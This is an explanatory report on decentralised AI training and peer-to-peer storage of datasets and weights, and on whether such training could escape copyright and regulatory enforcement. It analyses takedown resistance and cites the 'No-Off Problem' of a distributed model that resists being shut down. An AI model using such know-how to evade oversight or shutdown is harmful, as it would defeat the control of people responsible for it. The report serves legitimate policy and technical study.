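# Decentralised storage and training of AI models, and whether they could escape legal control of training data

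## The proposal and the argument that training could escape the law

Decentralised AI training means building one AI model on computers that many independent people and organisations own and connect over the internet. It is usually paired with decentralised storage, which keeps the model and its training data on a peer-to-peer network whose participants hold the files themselves, so that no single company hosts them. IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, is a well-known example. Researchers have combined decentralised training and storage in small experiments since at least 2021, and by March 2026 one group had trained a large language model with contributors who could join without permission.

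Disputes over AI and copyright usually involve a company that gathered data and trained a model on machines it owned or rented. A court can order such a company to pay, disclose information or stop. Some people argue that if a model were trained without a company or a data centre, a court would have nobody to order. Whether they are right depends on engineering as much as on law.

### Datasets, weights and gradients

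A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators, is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, which has the general structure ax + b. The numbers 2 and 5 determine what the function does, and replacing them with 4 and 7 makes the same input produce a different output. A modern network has billions of such numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has all of them can run the model.

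The weights start out random. To improve them, developers need a dataset, a large collection of examples, which for a language model consists mostly of text. As a California State Assembly committee paper explains, software breaks the data into small units called tokens, and the network has to predict the next token in a sequence. After each batch of predictions the software measures the error and works out, for every weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. This list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small step the other way:

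new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

People sometimes compare training a model to turning dials, though there are billions of dials and a large training run turns them all many thousands of times.

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, pre-trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens, a little over 1% as many, to make it behave like a chat assistant. Such later stages are called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training is still where developers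 copy text in bulk, so it is central to the copyright dispute.

### Why training normally happens in one data centre

A large training run needs thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and receives its own share of the data. At every step, each GPU calculates a gradient, the GPUs average their gradients, and all of them apply the same correction before the next step begins. This averaging requires sending a lot of data. Gensyn, which is building a decentralised training network and so has no reason to exaggerate the difficulty, works through a small case in *GPT@home*. If a model has one billion weights, stored at two bytes each, every GPU must send 2 gigabytes per step. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, that takes at least 16 seconds, during which the chips may sit idle. At the same rate,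 a model the size of Covenant-72B would take about 19 minutes per step.

Data centres solve this with very fast cables. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares about 100 megabytes per second on a standard internet connection with 200 gigabytes per second inside a cluster, which is 2,000 times faster.

Decentralised training is even harder for large models, which don't fit on one chip. According to Gensyn, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed over 10 terabytes of memory during training, while a single H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes. Developers therefore split large models across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results before there is any gradient to average. The chips work in lockstep, so one failure can halt all of them. Meta recorded more than 400 unexpected interruptions while training one of its Llama models,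 roughly eight a day, even with matched hardware and paid engineers in one building.

A family of methods developed since 2023 reopened the question by letting each copy of the model train separately for a while before it synchronises with the others. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that these methods often cut synchronisation traffic by a factor of up to 500, which brings it within range of ordinary internet speeds.

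### Distributed, decentralised and permissionless

Two very different groups can use those methods, and Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates confuse the two. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. Large AI companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. The biggest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and it is hard to find several times that amount in one place. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute the machines, with little or no central coordination.

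Their chart sorts training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

A company that moves from one site to five stays in the top row, and a court can still identify whom to contact. The legal argument concerns the bottom right-hand corner.

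Decentralised training may still have someone in charge. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across continents on up to 112 GPUs at a time. The organisers approved its contributors beforehand. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as having no central coordinator, but they also say that no training system had fully achieved this when they wrote. INTELLECT-1, their own example, therefore meets their definition only in part, and "little or no" central coordination describes the real projects better.

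Permissionless is a separate property, meaning that a run admits any participant without prior approval, as Covenant-72B did. Open entry does not determine who wrote the software, picked the dataset or pays for the servers.

### Who wants this, and why

The earliest precursor of decentralised training is volunteer computing. SETI@home, launched in 1999, had over five million people analysing radio signals on home computers at its peak, and in 2020 the protein-simulation project Folding@home was briefly faster than the world's largest supercomputer. Gensyn presents decentralised training as a successor to these projects. The comparison is imperfect because SETI@home's volunteers worked on separate batches and never had to communicate with one another, whereas training requires participants to communicate.

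Researchers combined decentralised training with IPFS to avoid relying on a central server. In *IPLS*, Pappas, Lalis and colleagues (2021) built a system in which phones or other devices each train on their own private data and exchange model updates through IPFS. They tested it with up to 50 simulated participants on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, its accuracy was within about a tenth of a percentage point of a version with a central server. This shows that the system works at a small scale, but it is little evidence about language models. *Decentralizing AI Computing* (2024) proposes running AI workloads over IPFS and public peer-to-peer networks, but has little technical substance. *UnifyFL* (2025) uses IPFS because it protects files against alteration and has no single point of failure.

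Blythman, Arshath and colleagues (2022), in *Libraries, Integrations and Hubs for Decentralized AI using IPFS*, made the fuller proposal, which was to store datasets and weights on IPFS and the related storage network Filecoin, alongside a peer-to-peer market for computing power. Their first complaint was cost, because three companies held about two thirds of the cloud market and AI developers had to pay what they charged. They also wanted experiments to be easier to reproduce, and they objected to platforms acting as gatekeepers. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had reversed a developer's changes to his own library and suspended his account, though the authors acknowledge that the changes were malicious. Hugging Face, the equivalent site for AI models, had come under pressure to restrict or remove some of them.

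Long, who works at the startup Pluralis Research, worries about concentrated power. He argues that training costs so much that soon only a handful of corporations and states will be able to do it, and that companies will not keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He proposes paying contributors with partial ownership of the model. To show how much computing power payment can attract, he cites Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, against 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 GPUs that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. This compares only electricity use. Bitcoin mining involves none of the arithmetic that training needs, so the figures indicate how willing people are to run machines for money, but not whether those machines would be useful for training.

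The case had persuaded investors to put about $145 million into such startups by mid-2025, according to an estimate by Kryś and colleagues. They add another motive: hospitals, companies and individuals might let a model train on private data that they would never give to an AI company.

Not all advocates claim that decentralised training is near the frontier. Jake Brukhman wrote in Fair Observer in July 2026 that the objections to it have been overcome one after another, but he accepts that it still trails the leading models. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, draws on 36 interviews and reports working alternatives almost everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

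Resistance to censorship is the motive closest to the legal question. Pirate Face, whose front page is titled *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, mirrors models from Hugging Face as torrents, which users download from one another. If Hugging Face deletes a model, the copies remain. Despite the project's name, the models it features carry the Apache-2.0 and MIT licences, which let anyone copy them.

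Most advocates do not set out to evade copyright, and several say they want to strengthen it. The community that Blythman and colleagues describe agrees to recognise its members' property rights. Sean Ren of the company Sahara AI, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Why transparency is needed to protect from AI copyright infringement*, argues that decentralised platforms would keep clear records of how developers train their models and give creators more control over their work. Finance Magnates' *AI Has a Copyright Problem* makes a similar case for a system in which owners could opt in or out. These promises come from people with something to sell or promote, and a record on a shared ledger is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest. But they do show that only a minority of advocates, if any, openly aim to escape the law. Decentralised tools could still make escape possible, even if their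 makers never wanted that.

### What "legal control" and "escape" mean

Legal control of training data consists of rules on what developers may copy for training, must disclose and must leave out, and the means to enforce those rules. The rules come from several bodies of law. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) compares the EU, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region, and its list for the EU alone includes copyright law, the GDPR (which protects personal data), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. In the United States, the rules depend largely on the courts, which are deciding whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without consent or payment.

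Some AI safety regulations impose duties on a developer once a training run passes a compute threshold, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). These duties depend on the size of the run, not its data, but authorities must know about a run before they can apply either these regulations or the laws on training data.

"Escape" can mean four things. Rights holders and regulators might never notice a training run. The run might be public, but nobody can identify the people behind it. Those people might be known, but no country's law applies to what they did. Or a rights holder might win in court, but nothing can be undone because the weights are already on thousands of computers.

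Hidden training, anonymous authors and weights that cannot be recalled are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Lidin and colleagues put their names on Covenant-72B, gave an email address and published the weights under an open licence. The run was neither hidden nor anonymous, but recalling every copy of the weights would be difficult.

### The escape argument

Advocates' slogans and legal commentary each contain parts of the argument, and some of the clearest statements come from researchers who consider the prospect dangerous. Assembled from these sources, the argument has seven premises.

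1. People can store training data where no order removes it. Pirate Face advertises links that "can never be taken down", and Blythman and colleagues describe IPFS as censorship-resistant.
2. Strangers can train a useful model together without a data centre. Lidin and colleagues offer Covenant-72B as proof, and report that it performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a conventional cluster.
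3. Nobody controls which data the participants use. In the design of Pappas and colleagues, each device trains on a private dataset and sends out only changes to the weights.
4. Nobody within a court's reach is answerable. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".
5. No country's law clearly covers the copying. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) still calls the legality of unlicensed training the big open question, and that is before anyone spreads the copying over a dozen countries.
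6. Authorities cannot see the run. A single enormous data centre is easy to find, as Kryś and colleagues point out; the same computing power in many small, scattered pools may not be.
7. Once the model is out, nobody can prove what went into it or undo the result. Willems (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Copyright Law*, a personal blog post, asserts that proving the use of pirated material is extraordinarily difficult and that removing it without retraining is nearly impossible.

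If all seven hold, rules on training data bind only those who choose to obey them.

Long adds a variant of the last premise, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". He imagines a model whose pieces stay spread across the network, so that no participant ever holds the complete weights. Such a model would be hard to stop because it keeps running as long as enough participants stay online, and those who earn money from it have a reason to stay. Long considers this the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. Willems, by contrast, has in mind a published model, which is hard to recall because everyone can have a copy.

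Every version of the argument assumes that strangers can train a useful model, since otherwise there would be nothing to regulate, and that nobody controls their choice of data, since otherwise a court could act against whoever did. The other premises depend on what "escape" means. If it means that the run is hidden, authorities must be unable to see it. If it means that the people involved are beyond a court's reach, they could be anonymous, though a known person in an uncooperative country may be just as hard to reach. The claim that no law applies rests on the unsettled state of copyright across borders. The claim that nothing can be undone rests on storage that resists removal and on the difficulty of tracing or extracting data once a model has absorbed it. Someone who defends only this last claim can concede that the run was public, its organisers known and the copying illegal.

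## Storing datasets and models on peer-to-peer networks

The first premise of the escape argument is that people can store training data where no legal order can remove it. On the ordinary web, a link points to a particular server that somebody owns. If the owner deletes the file, the link stops working, so a court or rights holder only has to deal with the owner. On a peer-to-peer network, many machines can supply the same file under the same link. At least one machine still has to hold the file, so the premise depends on how many people keep copies, where they keep them and whether anyone can make them stop.

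### How IPFS stores and finds a file

Trautwein, Raman and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Design and Evaluation of IPFS*. Several of them worked at Protocol Labs, which leads the development of IPFS. When someone adds a file, the software splits it into blocks, which are 256 kilobytes each by default. It runs every block through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, here 256 bits. Changing one letter in the block produces a completely different number, and nobody has publicly shown how to construct two different blocks that produce the same number. The number and a few labels for the hash function and data format together form the block's content identifier, or CID.

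The software then builds a parent block that lists the CIDs of the pieces, and hashes that as well. For a file that needs only one parent:

CID of the file = hash(CID of block 1, CID of block 2, …, CID of block n)

Larger files need more layers of parent nodes, up to a single root. Each node's hash depends on the ones below it, so the root's content identifier (CID) depends on every byte of the file.

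When someone adds a file to IPFS, its blocks stay on the publisher's own machine, which sends out only a provider record, a short entry pairing the CID with the machine's identifier. Participants store these records in a distributed hash table, a directory divided among them. The software treats machine identifiers and CIDs as 256-bit numbers and measures the distance between two of them by comparing them bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. For example, the four-bit numbers 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third place, which gives 0010, a distance of 2. The publisher's machine sends the record to the 20 peers whose identifiers are closest to the CID. Anyone who knows the CID can search for the same 20 peers, so the network needs no central index. The records expire after 24 hours, and the publisher's software renews them every 12.

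To retrieve the file, a machine first queries the peers it is already connected to, typically a few hundred. If none of them has it within a second, the machine searches the directory. It queries the three peers it knows that are closest to the CID, which return either the provider record or the names of closer peers, and it repeats this until it finds a record. If necessary, a second lookup turns the holder's identifier into a network address. The machine then connects, downloads the blocks, hashes each one and checks the result against the CID it requested, so it can accept blocks from peers it has no reason to trust.

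By default, anyone who downloads a file with IPFS software also provides it to others for a while, so popular files gain hosts automatically. The software eventually deletes these copies to free up space unless the user tells it to keep them, which is called pinning. Many people pay a pinning service to keep files on a machine that is always on, partly because most home routers block incoming connections. People without the software can use a gateway, a website that fetches files from the network and passes them to an ordinary browser.

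The hash lets users detect tampering, but it doesn't keep the file available, and nobody can rebuild a file from a 32-byte number. If the last holder deletes a dataset, its CID is still valid, but no one can supply the data. Corrections are also awkward, because removing a single book from a dataset creates a new version with a new CID, while the old version stays available under the old CID for as long as anyone hosts it.

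### BitTorrent and Filecoin

BitTorrent, which dates from 2001, also identifies data by hashes. A small torrent file lists the hashes of a download's pieces, and a magnet link contains only the hash that identifies this list. The people sharing a download form a swarm. Those with a complete copy are called seeders. The others trade pieces as they download, and the software favours peers that upload in return. A large swarm can therefore deliver a big dataset quickly without an expensive server. If the last seeder leaves and none of the remaining peers has a particular piece, nobody can finish the download. Pirate Face's promise of permanent links therefore depends on volunteers who continue to seed.

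Filecoin pays strangers to keep a file, which IPFS alone does not do. A client makes a deal with a storage provider for a fixed period, and the provider puts down a deposit. The provider encodes the data into a distinct copy and submits a proof of having done so, called a proof of replication. It must then regularly answer random challenges, which it can do in time only if it still has the data. These answers are called proofs of spacetime, and a provider that misses them loses money. The provider's obligation ends with the deal, and the proofs show only that it has the data, not that it will hand the data over. Balduf, Keizer and colleagues (2023), in *The Cloud Strikes Back*, also question whether such providers can match cloud companies on price and service.

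### How large the files are

Covenant-72B gives a sense of scale. At 4 bytes each, its 1.1 trillion training tokens make a dataset of 4.4 terabytes. At 2 bytes each, its 72.7 billion weights come to about 145 gigabytes. Over a connection of 110 megabits per second:

dataset: 4.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (110 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days

model: 145 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (110 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 10,500 seconds, or 2.9 hours

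At the default block size, IPFS would cut the dataset into about 17 million blocks and the model into more than half a million.

That speed is close to what IPFS has delivered in tests. In *Centralization in the Decentralized Web* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues had a machine in central Europe download 1,000 files of 10 megabytes for each number of hosts from 1 to 20. The average speed peaked at 14.54 megabytes (about 116 megabits) per second with two hosts. With more hosts, the software found files faster (in 0.4 seconds with 20 hosts, against 1.8 seconds with one) but downloaded them more slowly, because it spent time switching between sources. *A Closer Look into IPFS* (2024), by the same team, found that speeds tended to fall as files got larger, so 3.7 days may be optimistic for a dataset of several terabytes.

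Both the dataset and the model weights are easy to store. The whole dataset fits on one large consumer hard drive, so an individual can keep a copy. A training run needs the dataset to be available only until the participants have copied what they need. Lasting availability matters more for the finished weights, because the claim that nobody can recall a model depends on people still being able to get it years later.

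### Who holds the files in practice

Anyone can query the IPFS directory, and researchers have used this to count the machines behind it. Beginning in July 2021, Trautwein and colleagues ran a program every half hour that asked peers for lists of their neighbours. In the period they analysed most closely, they found 464,303 internet addresses in 152 countries. Fewer than 2.3% belonged to cloud companies, so they concluded that most people ran IPFS on their own hardware. Those machines were not very dependable, because 87.6% of their online sessions lasted less than eight hours and only 1.4% of peers were reachable more than 90% of the time.

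Balduf and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result from 101 crawls in April and May 2023. On average, 79.6% of the machines were in the cloud, and three companies hosted 51.9% of them. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted. Suppose a server in a data centre keeps one address for a month, while a home computer gets a new one every day. Counting addresses over the month gives one in the cloud and 30 elsewhere, a cloud share of about 3%, whereas counting machines online at a given moment gives one of each. When Balduf and colleagues counted addresses in their own data, the cloud share fell from 79.6% to 39.9%. They attribute the rest of the gap to the earlier study's far greater number of crawls, since every crawl picks up more short-lived home addresses. Cloud hosting may also have grown between the two studies. For storage, machines online at a given moment are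 the better measure, because a file can't be retrieved from a computer that is switched off.

Crawls miss most home computers, since those behind routers do not serve the directory. Balduf and colleagues therefore also looked up who was offering 5.6 million pieces of content over 28 days. Nearly 95% of the pieces had at least one host in the cloud, and 23% were hosted only there. The other 77% also had a host outside it or were hosted entirely elsewhere, so they might survive if every cloud company refused to carry them. But about 80% of the providers behind home routers relied on a cloud machine to relay connections, so losing the cloud would also cut off many of these providers, at least until they found another relay.

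The longest record comes from the 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, who collected more than 20 billion IPFS messages between March 2021 and August 2024. They identified 214 million complete files or directories and contacted the peers that supposedly held them, retrying every four hours for a week before giving up. Only 29.2% were replicated more than once, and 2.71%, or almost six million, more than five times. An ordinary file on IPFS therefore has very few hosts.

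The same study found that storage became more concentrated. In early 2021, 21.38% of peers hosted about 80% of the content; by August 2024, 5% of peers hosted 80.55%. The cloud's share of peers rose from 50.02% to 87.33%, and by the end cloud peers hosted 97.43% of the files. The hosting shares are estimates because the calculation assumes that every item is one 256-kilobyte block and that peers never leave. The 50.02% figure dates from a few months before Trautwein and colleagues began the crawls that put the cloud's share under 2.3%, which supports the view that their low figure came largely from counting addresses.

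The public core of the network has also shrunk. Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, crawled it 360 times in April 2026 and found an average of 8,166 machines that responded fully, compared with about 17,991 in the 2023 crawls. Both counts omit home computers behind routers, so the drop doesn't establish that IPFS as a whole has halved. The team also used the contact lists of ten peers to estimate how the machines were spread across countries and cloud companies, typically to within 10% of the figures from a full crawl. Researchers, and anyone who wants to know which companies to contact, can therefore monitor the network with little effort.

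Files are not reliably available when few computers host them and those computers stay online only briefly. For a 2024 study, Shi and colleagues tried to download about four million files that people had requested through a gateway roughly a year earlier. They got about half immediately. Most of the others took repeated attempts over six days, and they never retrieved a small portion. Fifty providers, many in data centres, supplied 95% of what they retrieved.

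### What removal can mean

The simplest way to remove a file is for its host to unpin it and let the software delete it. If no one else has a copy, the file is gone, and the provider records expire within a day. Hosts often drop files without any legal pressure. According to MetaMask's *How to pin IPFS files on Infura*, the pinning service Infura no longer issues new access keys, and only keys that were active in late 2024 still work. Customers who depend on one such company can lose their files if it stops hosting them, much as customers of an ordinary web host can.

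Deleting the original file does not remove copies held elsewhere. In *Secrets are forever*, Wu, Kondracki and colleagues (2024) studied files that people had probably shared by mistake, such as software containing passwords or private keys. When they checked 1,033 of these files again after six months, nearly 60% had no host left, but over 40% still had at least one, about 20% had more than one, and one file had more than 20. In the GitHub projects they examined, developers had removed or corrected nearly 60% of the leaked secrets, but the old versions remained available on IPFS. Deletion at the source therefore failed in a large minority of cases, even though few people had any reason to preserve the files.

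A gateway can refuse to fetch a file, which blocks access through that website but leaves the file on the network. Cloudflare, which operated a major gateway, described it as a cache in front of IPFS and said it could not remove content from the network. Gateway operators still receive copyright complaints. TorrentFreak's *Publishers Carpet-Bomb IPFS Gateway Operators With DMCA Notices* reports that a volunteer called Stanley received three copyright notices in one day in June 2023, listing 7,350 addresses on his gateway. He did not host the books and could not delete them, so he shut the gateway down.

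Protocol Labs has published a denylist since 2021 to coordinate blocking. *Guardians of the Galaxy* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2024) examined the list when it had over 410,000 entries. The researchers downloaded 368,762 of the files on it and on lists of phishing pages, and attributed about 88% to copyright complaints, mostly about books and academic papers. Protocol Labs acted on half of the items within 24 hours of a complaint, but items had circulated for an average of 713 days before they were listed, mainly because nobody had complained sooner. Only the gateways run by Protocol Labs blocked everything on the list. The other public gateways, including those of large companies, blocked less than 20%, and some filters missed the same content under an alternative form of its identifier.

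Operators of individual machines have even more freedom. According to Kubo's *content blocking* documentation, the official version of this widely used IPFS program comes with no denylist switched on, and each operator chooses whether to add one. Blocking would be more effective at the network indexers, which are fast central directories that supplement the distributed one. Balduf and colleagues warn that a company that controls such an index could block content under government pressure, and they urge developers to keep the distributed directory as a fallback.

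Internet carriers could also interfere with the connections between a file's hosts and the people who want it. Matter and Tran (2025), in *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*, looked at 3,000 frequently requested items in July 2025. Most had hosts in fewer than five of the independent networks that make up the internet. In simulations, a single hostile network could cut off more than 75% of the items for over 57% of the machines requesting them, but it could block only 0.5% to 8% of items for everyone. Files that are requested less often probably have less protection.

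The remaining option is to issue orders against the hosts themselves. IPFS hosts are easier to find than advocates of censorship resistance tend to suggest, because provider records publicly show which machine has which file. But many records had no usable address, so Sokoto and colleagues could locate only about 30% of the providers of denylisted files. They also found that one peer in the main directory offered more than 19% of the denylist. Forcing that peer offline would remove many copies but few files would vanish, because fewer than 0.1% of the listed items had only one host over the measurement period.

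Denylisted books had more hosts than the average file on IPFS, probably because enthusiasts deliberately copy them, whereas most uploads interest only the uploader. IPFS treats both the same way, so a dataset's survival depends mainly on how many people are willing to host it. Those people could face legal action, since sharing such files may itself infringe copyright.

### Books3, LAION-5B and Anna's Archive

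Books3 was a plain-text collection of about 197,000 books that the developer Shawn Presser released in 2020. He took the books from a pirate site, and the research group EleutherAI included them in the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. In 2023, the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance had Books3 removed from The Eye, the website that hosted the main copy. This ended the official download, but torrent copies continued to circulate. The text is only about 108 gigabytes, which takes a little over two hours to download at 110 megabits per second. Companies that had already downloaded the books also kept them. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a co-founder of Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, more than two years before the takedown.

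In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset down, checked it against lists from child-protection organisations and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B with 2,236 links removed. Existing copies of the original remained, and LAION had to ask the laboratories still using them to switch. Models already trained on the original were also unchanged. The images were on other people's servers, so they had to be removed from each website separately. Hosts can recognise the old dataset by its hash and refuse to carry it, but only if they choose to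 check.

Anna's Archive, a shadow library (a site that offers pirated books and papers), has had far more determined opponents. It appeared in late 2022, after US authorities seized the web addresses of another shadow library, Z-Library. Sokoto and colleagues recount that Anna's Archive then announced it had moved Z-Library's contents to IPFS. Advocates recommend IPFS for resisting removal, which the site's operators had a strong motive to do. But the operators later added a note to the announcement saying that IPFS was not yet ready, that they would stop hosting files on it themselves and that volunteers should use torrents instead.

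Courts have since acted against the site's addresses and the companies that serve it. In July 2025, a Brussels court ordered internet providers and other intermediaries to block Anna's Archive and several similar sites. In January 2026, its .org address stopped working after Spotify and the major record labels sued in New York over its mass copying of music. The New York court ordered domain and hosting companies to stop serving the site. The same month, a federal court in Ohio ordered the operators to delete catalogue data taken from OCLC, a library cooperative. The anonymous operators did not defend themselves in court, and the site moved to other addresses.

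These orders took down web addresses and cut off services from companies that a court could name. They did not affect the torrents that volunteers around the world had already copied, and removing those would mean finding and stopping every seeder. The first premise therefore holds in a limited form for a collection that enough people are determined to keep. A court can order any host it identifies to delete its copy, but it has no practical way to get every copy deleted. A new training dataset does not yet have enough people committed to keeping it available, and until it does, an order against a few hosts could make it unavailable.

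## Training one model over the internet, and how large it can get

The second premise of the escape argument is that strangers who have a dataset can combine enough computing power over the internet to train a model on it, without a data centre. Slow connections long ruled this out for large models. Methods published since 2023 have removed most of this obstacle, and the main limit now is how many powerful machines a group of strangers can gather.

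### Why ordinary training fails on a home connection

In ordinary training, the machines average their gradients after every step, so the amount they send grows with the size of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, if its developers had trained it over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each machine has to send its own gradient and receive the average, so every step moves two 32-bit numbers per weight:

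2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. Communication alone would therefore take more than 5,000 years. More volunteers would not help, because each would process fewer examples but would still have to send a complete gradient at every step. If each step took ten minutes, the participants could train a model with about 600 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Covenant-72B.

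### Synchronising less often

The machines do not have to synchronise after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted an older idea from training on mobile phones, which was to let each copy of the model train alone for a while. They worked at Google DeepMind and wanted to link clusters in different places, but the same method suits volunteers. A round of DiLoCo has four steps:

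1. Every participant starts from the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, H.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is the pseudo-gradient, the total change over the round.
4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients, use the average to update the shared weights and start the next round.

The update also includes momentum, a running total of earlier rounds' changes, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster. With H = 500, the participants communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training.

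Copies that train separately drift apart, and the average of two good models can be a bad one, so it is not obvious that this method should work. Douillard and colleagues tested it on a model with 150 million weights, using eight copies and a different kind of text for each. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model's predictions leave for the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing, and 16.23 for a single machine with an eighth of the data. The DiLoCo copies started from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training, but starting from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised it by 2.9%.

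The largest model in those tests had 400 million weights. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 10 billion, and found that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow but gets worse as the number of copies increases. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss (its average prediction error) was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion weights, and it was still ahead at 4 and 10 billion.

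Douillard and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more copies generally improved the model, up to a point. The two results are compatible because each extra copy in the 2023 experiments brought its own data and computing power, whereas Charles and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among the copies. An extra volunteer therefore still helps, but contributes less than the same machine would in a data centre.

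Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants (about 8 to the power 4.4) would need 1.5 to the power 4.4, or roughly six times, as much computing as a data centre to reach the same quality. That would be expensive but would not rule out training this way. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the eight copies in the experiments.

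### Sending less each time

DiLoCo reduces how often peers communicate, but not how much they send each time. At 32 bits per weight, a pseudo-gradient for Covenant-72B is about 291 gigabytes, which takes almost six hours to upload at 110 megabits per second. Peers in the Covenant-72B run trained for only 20 minutes between synchronisations, so each upload had to be far smaller.

They used SparseLoCo, a method that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed at Covenant AI, the company behind the run, and at universities in Montreal. Each peer sends only the largest changes, in a very coarse form, and saves the rest for later. For one peer in one round:

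pseudo-gradient: Δ = starting weights − weights after H steps

total to send: c = β × e + Δ

message: s = Q(Top-k(c))

new remainder: e = c − s

Here e is what the peer has not yet managed to send from earlier rounds, and β is a number slightly below 1 (0.95 in Covenant-72B) that makes old remainders fade. Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. Q is quantisation, which rounds each value to one of a few levels. Every peer then averages the messages and applies the result:

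new weights = starting weights − α × average of all messages

The number α sets how far to move. Saving the remainder is called error feedback. Ignoring rounding, suppose a block has four values and a peer may send only one. In the first round the pseudo-gradient is (0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). The peer sends 0.8 and keeps (0, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). In the second round the pseudo-gradient is (0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0). Adding 0.95 times the remainder gives about (0.2, 0.59, −0.2, 0.19), so the peer sends the second value. A small change that persists over several rounds is eventually sent, while random fluctuations tend to cancel out before they are sent.

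The Covenant-72B peers divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. A position within a block takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096, and each value takes 2 bits, enough for four levels:

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits per block

896 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight, or about 146 times less than 32 bits

72.7 × 10⁹ weights × 0.22 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 2 × 10⁹ bytes, or 2 gigabytes per peer per round

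Positions take up most of the message. A more elaborate code could shorten each one to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found the encoding took too much work. They synchronised every 30 steps, so each peer sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent 32-bit gradients at every step.

Discarding nearly all of the values did little harm in a controlled test. Sarfi and colleagues trained models with 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens, using eight copies. The comparison included DeMo, a method from the startup Nous Research that also compresses the updates but sends them at every step. SparseLoCo and DiLoCo synchronised every 15 steps, and SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the values. The totals below are the message size multiplied by the number of synchronisations.

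| Method | Size of each message | Synchronisations | Total sent | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

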